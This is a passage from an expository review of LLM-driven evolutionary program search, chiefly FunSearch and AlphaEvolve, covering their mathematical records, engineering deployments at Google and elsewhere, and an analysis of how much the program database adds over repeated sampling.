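Lu's proof is a mathematical construction with a final computer check, but one part of it uses FunSearch's 512-point set. Dropping one coordinate from each point projects the set into seven dimensions, and the 160 places where two points then coincide form the core of one of Lu's building blocks. The set did not improve the capacity bound in 2023, but three years later it helped Lu improve the bound by more than three times as much as FunSearch had.

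All these improvements are small compared with the remaining gap to the best upper bound on the capacity, about 2.755. FunSearch closed 0.4% of the gap between Tyrrell's lower bound and that upper bound, and Lu's result brings the total to about 2%.

### Matrix multiplication and tensor rank

The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One of the seven is

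(a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂),

and each entry of the answer is a sum or difference of some of these products. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Every method of this kind computes some number R of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the R products. To test whether a choice of weights is correct, number the 16 entries of each matrix and let T(p,q,r) be 1 if entry p of the first matrix times entry q of the second contributes to entry r of the answer, and 0 if not. The method works if

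T(p,q,r) = Σₛ u(p,s) v(q,s) w(r,s) for every p, q and r,

where s runs from 1 to R and u, v and w are the weights. The three-dimensional array T is a tensor, and the smallest R for which such weights exist is its rank. With R = 48, there are 2,304 weights to find and 4,096 equations to satisfy.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights numerically, rather than prompting the model for them. The evolution started from a standard optimiser and took 15 mutations. The changes included smaller starting values, random noise, and a penalty that pushes the weights towards whole and half numbers, so that rounding gives an exact solution. The search found a method that uses 48 multiplications and has complex weights, which involve the square root of −1.

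### Which matrix records fell

Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for this problem in 56 years. That is true of methods that work for complex numbers and can be applied recursively to the blocks of larger matrices. Researchers already had methods with 48 multiplications or fewer that did not meet both conditions.

In 2022, Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The method works in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, but not with ordinary numbers.

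Other methods depend on the order of multiplication not mattering. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 based on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

For 4-by-4 matrices, this takes 32 products of the first kind. Each row can share its products a₁a₂ and each column its products b₁b₂, which adds 16 for a total of 48. But the identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂, which is generally false when the entries are themselves matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks.

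Applying the method recursively compounds the reduction in multiplications. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of AlphaEvolve's method need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This count leaves out additions and data movement. In theory, other algorithms need far fewer multiplications than either, but only for matrices too large to be practical.

The complex weights were a drawback for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. A month after the announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this drawback with a change of coordinates that turns all the weights in AlphaEvolve's solution into ordinary fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then improved the numerical accuracy,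 still with 48 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all, by at most three multiplications each. For example, multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-6 one now takes 90 multiplications instead of 93. One of the 14 follows from the 4-by-4 result. A 4-by-8 matrix is two 4-by-4 matrices side by side, so the record for multiplying a 4-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 one fell from 2 × 49 to 2 × 48.

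For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications, though there may have been little room to improve. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves by an exhaustive computer search that 22 multiplications are not enough in the arithmetic of 0 and 1. A 22-multiplication method that uses halves could still exist, but one whose weights are all whole numbers could not, because replacing each weight with its remainder after division by 2 would give a method in that arithmetic.

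### Small margins on more than 50 problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched results are probably already the best possible. A match is also weaker evidence of discovery than an improvement, because the known answer may have been in the model's training data.

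Most of the improvements are small. Novikov and colleagues plot nine of them, and the largest is about 1.5%. The table tracks four of AlphaEvolve's results into 2026. Higher values are better except for minimum overlap.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Change | Later result | Source of later result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Minimum overlap | 0.3809269 | 0.3809230 | −0.001% | 0.380876 | TTT-Discover |
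| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | +0.2% | 604 | Collaborating AI agents |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | +0.8% | 0.961 | AlphaEvolve, longer run |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | +1.2% | 1.21 | Hyra |

In Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the numbers from 1 to 2n are divided into two groups of n, and every number in the second group is subtracted from every number in the first. The aim is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With n = 2, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} give −1, −2, 2 and 1, each once. For large n, some difference must occur at least about 0.379n times, and the record is the smallest multiple of n that anyone has shown to be achievable.

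Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the value from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Calculated with more digits, the improvement is about twice as large, but it still closed only 0.2% of the gap to the proven limit of 0.379005. TTT-Discover has closed 2.6% of the gap. In September 2026, Beck and colleagues listed TTT-Discover's result as the best published. They came within 0.00001 of it with a much smaller frozen model and a simpler search. They also list the 1.21 for sums and differences, which came from a system called Hyra.

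The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve searched for an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, with a penalty for each overlapping pair. Once the total penalty was tiny, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement must exist nearby. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) reports that AI agents collaborating on the EinsteinArena platform later reached 604 in 11 dimensions, so AlphaEvolve's record was at least 11 below the maximum.

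AlphaEvolve's quick first run set a record of 0.8962 for the second autocorrelation inequality. Christopher Boyer and Zane Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing this result, the AlphaEvolve researchers ran their search for longer. Within hours the search was also using gradient methods, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. AlphaEvolve's first result was lower partly because the run was short.

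### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports on 67 problems, including some that the researchers tried only briefly and some where AlphaEvolve did worse than published results. The successes it covers in most detail concern Kakeya sets in finite grids, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to build such a set with as few points as possible.

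The researchers used generalizer mode, in which one program must work for many grid sizes. In three dimensions, for any prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The best earlier formula has the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in how the remainder grows.

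Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved that the formula holds for all such primes, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was identical to a published one except in a three-dimensional slice of the grid. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though they acknowledge that slower numerical experiments might have led to the same construction.

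The work on Nikodym sets depended more on people. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built promising sets from complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. Starting from these sets, the mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and random choices, and obtained smaller sets than any known before. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the study, gives the details in a separate paper.

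In a two-dimensional version of the problem, adding one fact to the prompt improved the results. In a grid of q by q points, where q is the square of a prime, the best known Nikodym sets leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points, far fewer when q is large. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set of the better size was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve quickly found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the best known size.

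### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

On some problems, AlphaEvolve needed mathematical help from the researchers. One example is the search for difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6}, for example, covers 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, which James Singer published in 1938.

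AlphaEvolve also did better at particular cases than at general rules. One problem is to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a different direction, so that together they cover the least area. For fixed values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by Uri Keich within five to ten rounds. When the researchers prompted it for a readable program that works for every n, its results were worse than Keich's for large n. A further hint to try an unevenly spaced arrangement did not fix this. AlphaEvolve made progress when the prompt suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

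The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. For problems that need a deep new idea, it is "likely not the right tool to use". They suggest that its failures could help identify such problems, though this would require care because a few words of advice turned some failures into successes.

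### Davis's criticism of FunSearch

Davis wrote his review in January 2024, less than a month after Google DeepMind announced FunSearch. He objected to the publicity more than to the mathematics. *MIT Technology Review* reported that a language model had been used to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics", although the cap set problem remains unsolved. Davis considered the results moderately interesting and no more important than those of earlier AI systems, but acknowledged that he was not an expert in the field.

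The size of the improvements supports him. FunSearch's other results are similar. It found larger structures for two cases of a problem about sending messages without error over a noisy channel, but as far as Davis could tell, they did not improve the estimate of how much information the channel can carry. Lu's use of the 512-point set counts against his view, since it gave one of FunSearch's finds a value that nobody could have known about in 2024.

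Davis also argued that the results cannot be used to judge the model's mathematical ability, because nobody told the model what the functions in its prompts were for. He wrote that even a superhuman mathematician in its place would have had no chance to use its knowledge. This is a strong objection to treating FunSearch's records as evidence of mathematical understanding, though users could describe the problem in comments. The objection applies much less to AlphaEvolve, because its prompts can include an explanation of the problem.

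Another complaint was that Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not say which other problems they had tried, so readers could not tell whether they had reported only the successes. This is still unclear for FunSearch, but the 67-problem study reports AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes.

The discovery of the symmetry impressed Davis most, and he credited it almost entirely to Jordan Ellenberg, a cap set expert on the FunSearch team. Such exchanges between program and mathematician have since happened again, with Nikodym sets and with the conversion of AlphaEvolve's complex-number matrix method to one that uses fractions. Davis had doubted they would, because several earlier successes of AI in mathematics had led to nothing further. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes a search for pairs of permutations that used an open version of FunSearch and cost about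 $10 in model calls. According to the paper, larger models brought no visible improvement, and programs evolved for particular cases tend not to work well on others.

Davis's prediction that FunSearch would remain a niche method is harder to judge. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues checked 85 of the 110 solutions by computer. Of those, 75 rest on a complete formal proof and only ten on a finite object, such as a counterexample, which is the kind of result that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for. AI has become far more important in mathematics than Davis's review suggested, but much of that work is now in proofs, where a program database has no obvious score to improve.

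## What the searches found in engineering

An engineering search usually starts from a task that people have already written code for, so researchers nearly always measure the gain against human work. Some of the resulting programs are now in daily use, while others have only done well in tests.

### Packing items as they arrive

FunSearch's main engineering example is online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two textbook rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the bin that will have the least room left.

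FunSearch evolved a function that gives each bin a priority. The skeleton limits the choice to bins with enough room, so a bad function can waste space but can't overfill a bin. During the search, the evaluator used sets of 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to model real data. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the results on sets of 10,000 items. They excluded any function that referred to the number of bins, because such a function might not work on sets of other sizes.

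Over ten runs, FunSearch's evolved heuristics used an average of 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for the textbook rule best fit and 4.20% for another, first fit. If the minimum were 4,000 bins, best fit would use 156 extra bins and FunSearch's heuristics about 18. The heuristics from all ten runs beat both textbook rules.

First fit and best fit are general rules, however, while FunSearch could adapt its heuristics to one distribution of item sizes. A person who tuned a rule to the same data might also have beaten best fit. FunSearch's benchmark gain over these standard human methods therefore doesn't show how well it would do against a specialist.

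### A scheduling formula in Google's data centres

Assigning computing jobs to machines is bin packing with two sizes, because each job needs both processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, since no further job can use them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to rewrite the function that ranks machines for each job, starting from the one in production. The result was a single formula:

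score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processors and free memory that the job would take. Machines with higher scores are more likely to get the job, though other objectives also affect the scheduler's choice.

The last two terms, m/c and c/m, add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. They favour machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory:

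| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | Score | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 16 | 64 GB | −2.50 | 12 processors, 48 GB |
| B | 8 | 32 GB | −3.00 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| C | 4 | 16 GB | −4.00 | Nothing |
| D | 5 | 64 GB | −4.56 | 1 processor, 48 GB |

Machine D ranks last because the job would leave 48 GB of memory with only one processor to use it. Best fit would put the job on C, which it fills exactly, but this formula ranks the emptier machines A and B higher. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's workloads, so it may not suit other data centres.

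After the formula beat the old function in simulations on held-out workloads, Google deployed it across its whole fleet, where measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred the formula to a reinforcement learning system because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

The formula is so short that the same model might have written it after enough independent attempts. Novikov and colleagues did not test this. They compared AlphaEvolve with the model alone on only two mathematical problems, and made no such comparison for any of its four results on Google's own systems.

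### Two kernels and a circuit

A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a specialised chip. Kernels that multiply large matrices divide the work into blocks called tiles. Small tiles waste time moving data, and large ones may not fit in the chip's fast memory. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and what else the chip is doing.

AlphaEvolve evolved the heuristic that chooses tile sizes for a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The heuristic changes only how the kernel divides the work, so it can't change what the kernel calculates. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the heuristic Google's experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

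Total training time fell by much less than the kernel's running time because training involves many other calculations. If the kernel does 23% more work per second, its running time falls by about 19%, so a 1% cut in the total implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Google uses the heuristic in production. Novikov and colleagues also report that the search took days, while engineers would have needed months.

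In another search, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs) that Google's compiler had already generated and optimised from a FlashAttention kernel. FlashAttention is a widely used fast method for computing attention, the step in which a language model computes how strongly each fragment of text bears on the others. The evaluator measured the running time of the rewritten code and compared its output with that of the original on random inputs. Because random tests can miss rare errors, human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

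For one configuration of one model, the kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report using the new code in production, so these are benchmark gains over the compiler's output.

AlphaEvolve also edited a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. It removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit's description in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked, and Google included the edit in a forthcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the edit may not make the finished chip any better. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) describes the edit but doesn't mention this.

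### Cloud costs and other research problems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that computer systems suit this kind of search because researchers can measure performance by running the code, often in a simulator that needs little computing power. They tried 11 problems, mainly with OpenEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days researchers spent preparing it.

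One problem was to finish a computing job by a deadline at the lowest cost. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the usual price, but can take them back at any time. The job must then restart on another machine, which delays it.

The best published policy, Uniform Progress, is designed to keep a job progressing at a steady rate. A job with ten hours of work and a 20-hour deadline should be half finished after ten hours. If the job is behind schedule, the policy uses any spot instance available, however briefly it may last. If restarting takes 12 minutes and the company takes the machine back after 15, the job gains only three minutes of work.

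OpenEvolve started from a simpler policy and ran for 400 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It evaluated each policy in the simulator from the study that introduced Uniform Progress and treated any policy that missed a deadline as invalid. The best evolved policy tracks how long recent spot instances have lasted. When they have been unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits for a better one.

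Its savings were 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% higher on individual workloads. Cheng and colleagues report the result on the full set of recorded workloads, which apparently includes the 30% that the search used for feedback, so the gain on new workloads may be somewhat smaller.

A second search reduced the time needed to balance work among GPUs running mixture-of-experts models. These models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Heavily used experts need copies on several GPUs. The starting program, published by DeepSeek, took 540 milliseconds to reassign the experts. An AI company's private version balanced the work just as evenly in 19.6 milliseconds, and the evolved program was faster still.

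Cheng and colleagues report that last gain as fivefold in their text but twofold in their results table. Either way, it is much smaller than the 28-fold difference between the two human-written programs. Other results also vary within the paper, such as the improvement in ordering database transactions, which is 34% in one place and 20% in another.

The table below lists some of the other comparisons, using the figures from their table of results.

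| Problem | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spot instances in several regions | Extended Uniform Progress | 26% lower cost |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | Published method | 18.5% lower cost |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | Published method | Similar cache use, 3.9 times as fast |
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Published method | 9% better repair score |
| Moving data between clouds | Published method | Same cost |
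| Compressing a model's weights | Work in progress | Similar size, 14.2% worse text prediction |

Nine of the 11 searches beat the program they were compared with, one matched it and one did worse. Cheng and colleagues call the results a lower bound on what such systems can do, because different students ran the searches without systematic tuning. That may be right, but they did not run the same models without a database, so the results don't establish a lower bound on how much the database contributed.

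### Speeding up existing software

*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes Darwin, an evolutionary search that produced more than 40 versions of a production database kernel within hours. The best version combined five optimisations and ran 2.6 times as fast as the original. In a wider test on open-source software, the 20 systems that improved most gained 13.8% on average, so the average for all the systems tested must be lower.

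Autoperf, a tool built around Darwin, is also in regular use on tens of code repositories for Microsoft products. It uses measurements from live systems to decide what to optimise, and an automated reviewer looks for faults in the changes so that people have less to check. This is a second example of evolutionary search in production, but its regular use is not a measure of how much computing time it saves.

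Scientific software needs stricter checks, because a small numerical error could alter a result without causing a crash. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, used a program database to translate two functions from Geant4, a particle simulator, so they could run on GPUs. Their evaluator combined formal checks, numerical comparisons, and tests of the physics and of GPU safety. They also kept a second database of "certificates", which record why a program failed and forbid the same error in later programs. In one experiment, the certificates raised the share of programs that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%.

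The new functions ran 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the originals, including the time spent moving data. But the originals ran on CPUs and the new functions on GPUs, so much of the gain may come from the hardware. For one function, Jha and colleagues could compare the evolved program with an expert's GPU version, and the evolved program processed 14.9% more data in the same time. They have not yet measured the effect on a complete simulation.

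### Quantum algorithms from teams of agents

Google DeepMind's largest recent improvements in algorithm design came from teams of Gemini 4 agents, not from AlphaEvolve. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used these teams to design programs for future quantum computers. Their method has no program database. Each researcher chose how to organise a team, so a team could have run its own evolutionary search, but the overall system did not require one.

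The teams share a wiki that holds the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. New teams can start from the best program, so the wiki partly serves as a program database, but no selection rule picks parents from a scored population. Unlike FunSearch's database, the wiki also records what has failed for use in later attempts. One team's proof that a shortcut could not work led two other teams to drop similar proposals. The agents also discuss unproven ideas at scheduled conferences.

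An ordinary evaluator cannot run most of these programs, because conventional computers can't simulate quantum programs of this size. Instead, the agents must prove in Lean that the program is correct and uses no more resources than stated. Resource use is a number, so the agents can also tell which of two correct programs is better. For most of the problems, it is the number of qubits, a quantum computer's basic units of memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, an especially demanding operation.

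The teams reduced this cost by a factor of 11.8 compared with an earlier method for a calculation used in fusion research, and by a factor of 2.49 for a drug-metabolism problem. Shirobokov and colleagues had first lowered the published cost for the drug-metabolism problem to account for other researchers' later improvements. Without this adjustment, the gain would have looked about twice as large.

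The biggest reduction, more than 290-fold, was for computing the arcsine function. For this task, the agents could start with a restricted kind of program that conventional computers can test in seconds. That stage produced a reduction of about 260-fold, and the formal proofs allowed a further 11% cut. The earlier method dates from 2018 and was less accurate.

Shirobokov and colleagues also traced where the ideas behind the improvements came from. Across the three scientific problems, an average of 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. These figures do not show how well the teams would have done without the wiki, because the researchers did not run that experiment.

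Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search on quantum programs in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. Models proposed circuits for eight tasks, and an independent evaluator checked and scored them. On seven tasks, the search reduced both the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation, compared with the best earlier designs. The two projects used different models, problems and checks, so their results cannot show whether agent teams or evolutionary search works better. Both projects reduced calculated resource requirements relative to human designs. Shirobokov and colleagues note that their scientific programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to have.

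Google also uses agent teams for more conventional engineering. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, published in November 2026, credits recent results in systems software and machine learning to teams of agents working with human experts.

### Comparisons with the same model

Apart from tests on programming contests and Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, few engineering studies compare a search with the same model working alone. Salesforce's CodeEvolve (2026), a different system from the open CodeEvolve, does make this comparison. It sped up seven functions by an average factor of 15.22. Such an average can depend heavily on one function. If six functions became twice as fast, the seventh would have to become about 95 times as fast to produce the same average.

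Salesforce's system beat a single pass by the model on five of the seven functions. On the other two, a single pass did at least as well as the search. The five wins are weak evidence that the database helps, because repeated sampling with the same evaluator might have produced some of the same gains. Oved and colleagues' tests on computer systems are a fairer comparison because they gave each method the same number of tokens.

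## The same model with and without the database

Researchers can measure what a database adds by comparing search that uses it with repeated sampling from the same model, scored by the same evaluator. Google DeepMind ran this comparison for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Arithmetic shows how large the difference could be and when there should be none.

### Finding improvements together or one at a time

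If one sample succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average. Suppose a good program needs m separate improvements to the starting program, and each sample has probability p of containing any given one. Under repeated sampling, a single reply must contain all m, which happens with probability pᵐ and so takes 1/pᵐ samples on average. A search that keeps its improvements finds the first in an average of 1/p samples, puts the improved program in the next prompt, and finds the second in another 1/p, so all m improvements take an average of m/p samples.

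With p = 0.01 and m = 3, repeated sampling needs 1,000,000 samples on average, while the search that keeps improvements needs 300. After 1,000 samples, the search has a 99.7% chance of having found all three improvements, compared with 0.1% for repeated sampling.

Repeated sampling multiplies the numbers of samples that the separate improvements need, while a search that keeps improvements adds those numbers together. If the three improvements have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 per sample, repeated sampling needs an average of 10 million samples and the search needs 10,110, of which the rarest improvement takes 10,000. FunSearch's best run on the 15-digit admissible set was similar, with about 95% of its model calls going to the last 75 strings.

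The saving depends on an evaluator that can detect when part of a solution is correct. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proves this for a small case with 64 candidates, one for each combination of six yes-or-no choices. Only one candidate is correct. Testing the six choices separately identifies it in six checks, while testing whole candidates takes 60 checks to pass a 95% chance of success.

Short experiments show the pattern the arithmetic predicts. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed changes to nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, in rounds of 80. The search had nothing to build on in the first round and finished it about level with repeated sampling, but it was ahead from the second round on. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 64 programs per run for controlling mobile networks. Repeated sampling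 gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving.

Applying the formula to a real search requires a value for m. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four open systems. The chain from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming. On the mathematical problems, the median run reached its best score about three quarters of the way through, around iteration 75. Six successes in 75 attempts would put p at about 0.08, and at that rate a single reply would contain all six improvements about once in 3.8 million samples.

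That figure is almost certainly far too high. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the most common edits adjusted numerical settings, and a model could often choose good settings while writing the code around them. They also found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, so some steps may only restore what previous ones removed. A chain of edits can therefore contain fewer separate discoveries than edits, and this may be true of the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result.

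### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation treats the improvements as independent, but a single reply often contains several related changes. A reply that introduces linear programming for the circles' radii may well adjust the centres too. If the first improvement still has a probability of 0.01, but a reply containing it has an even chance of also containing the second, and a reply containing both has an even chance of containing the third, repeated sampling needs 400 samples instead of a million. The search that keeps improvements needs at most about 104, so its advantage falls from more than 3,000-fold to about fourfold.

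It also assumes that the model is as likely to improve a stored program as it was to improve the first one. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 150 chains of 300 rewrites each, a language model produced a median of only about ten different program structures per chain, while conventional genetic programming produced 143. Most of the model's changes swapped one variable or constant for another. If the next improvement needs a new structure, the model may be less likely to write it when the prompt shows an old one, and starting from scratch could work better.

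The total of m/p also holds only if the search rewrites its best program every time. A basic MAP-Elites grid with seven filled cells would choose that program for only one prompt in seven. If the other six parents contributed nothing, the average wait in the first example would rise from 300 samples to 2,100. That is still far less than a million, so a database can use most of its samples for variety and keep most of the advantage.

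When m is 1, the database has no advantage. Both methods need 1/p samples, and the database uses more tokens per sample because its prompts contain earlier programs. Oved and colleagues measured token use for three open search methods using GPT-5-mini. Each program from an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, including retries, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7. The extra tokens can also outweigh a small advantage when every step is easy. With p = 0.5 and m = 3, repeated sampling needs eight samples and the database needs six, but those six would use about four times as many tokens as the eight independent samples.

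### Scores that help, stall or mislead

The remaining assumption is that each improvement raises the score. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) shows how much this assumption matters, using strings of bits instead of programs. Its simplest search starts with a random string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the new string unless it scores lower. The target is the string of all 1s.

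If the score counts the 1s, the search can fix one bit at a time. When k bits are still wrong, a step corrects exactly one of them with a probability of at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the waits gives an average of at most

en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

steps, which is 196 for 20 bits. Guessing whole strings at random takes about a million attempts, because there are 2²⁰ strings.

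Other scores for the same 20 bits give very different results:

| How the score behaves | Search that keeps the best string | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rises with every correct bit | Under 200 steps | About 1 million |
| Drops after 17 correct bits until all 20 are correct | 8,000 to 22,000 steps to cross the gap | About 1 million |
| Is 0 for every string except the target | No advantage over guessing | About 1 million |
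| Rises with every wrong bit, but is highest for the target | About 10²⁶ steps | About 1 million |

In the second case, the search must change the last three bits at once, so the probabilities of getting each one right multiply again for that part of the problem. In the third, the score contains no information about which strings are close. In the last case, the search soon reaches the string with every bit wrong and can then leave it only by flipping all 20 bits at once. Independent guessing does far better there because it doesn't follow the score away from the correct string.

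Real program databases are less rigid than this search. Islands and grids can preserve a weaker program long enough for the model to turn it into a better one, but they can't supply information that the score lacks. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore recommend FunSearch for problems whose scores measure the size of an improvement, rather than only pass or fail.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives AlphaEvolve's customers similar advice. For a program that plays in a tournament, it warns against counting only the matches won, because many programs will tie. It suggests

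score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible),

with w below 1. If two programs each win three matches, and one scores 60% of the possible points and the other 20%, a w of 0.5 gives them 3.3 and 3.1. An extra win always counts for more than any number of points. With too large a w, the search could collect points at the expense of winning, which would turn a helpful score into a misleading one.

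### FunSearch with parts removed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on I(15,10), the problem of finding a full admissible set of 3,003 strings. They ran the complete system and four reduced versions five times each, and plotted the results for up to about 2.5 million generated programs.

| Version | Change | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---:|
| Full system | None | 2 of 5 |
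| One parent | Each prompt shows one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | All programs share a single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Every prompt is the user's original one | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The model writes code that lists all the candidate strings in order of preference | 0 of 5 |

On their own, two successes in five runs against none in five are weak evidence, as they were in the comparison of Codey with StarCoder. At the usual 95% confidence level, five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. Cost is one likely reason for the small number of runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an experiment with two million samples costs $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, so 25 runs would cost $20,000 to $35,000.

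Romera-Paredes and colleagues' better evidence is the average distance from a full set, which uses all five runs, including any that failed. The complete system came closest. They report that removing evolution or the skeleton especially hurt performance, but they show the averages only as curves on a chart.

The version without evolution is much stronger than a model answering once, because it kept the evaluator, the skeleton and the restriction to symmetric sets, and could choose the best of millions of programs. The full system's lead therefore can't come from having more attempts or from filtering out bad code. That lead is the most direct evidence that FunSearch's database helped the model. It also fits Romera-Paredes and colleagues' description of the model's role, which is to make suggestions that "marginally improve" on stored programs.

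The comparison doesn't show which feature of the database mattered. Always using the original prompt removes the islands, the clusters and the second parent as well as the improved programs. Those programs could help both as better starting points and as examples of the kind of code that works on this problem. One could separate these effects by sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt that contains a good program from the middle of a successful run. If that did nearly as well as evolution, a few good examples would account for most of the gain.

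The other rows cover different changes to the system. Using one island removes both the separate populations and the resets that copy programs between them, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The one-parent version differs from the full system by only one successful run, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that it also did worse on the eight-dimensional cap set problem.

The version without a skeleton still had a database, but its code had to order all the strings, while the full system's code only had to give a priority to one string at a time. Other software then built the set in the same way for both. The version without a skeleton failed, so the database was not enough when the model had a less convenient task. Some of FunSearch's success on I(15,10) is therefore due to the people who chose the form of the program.

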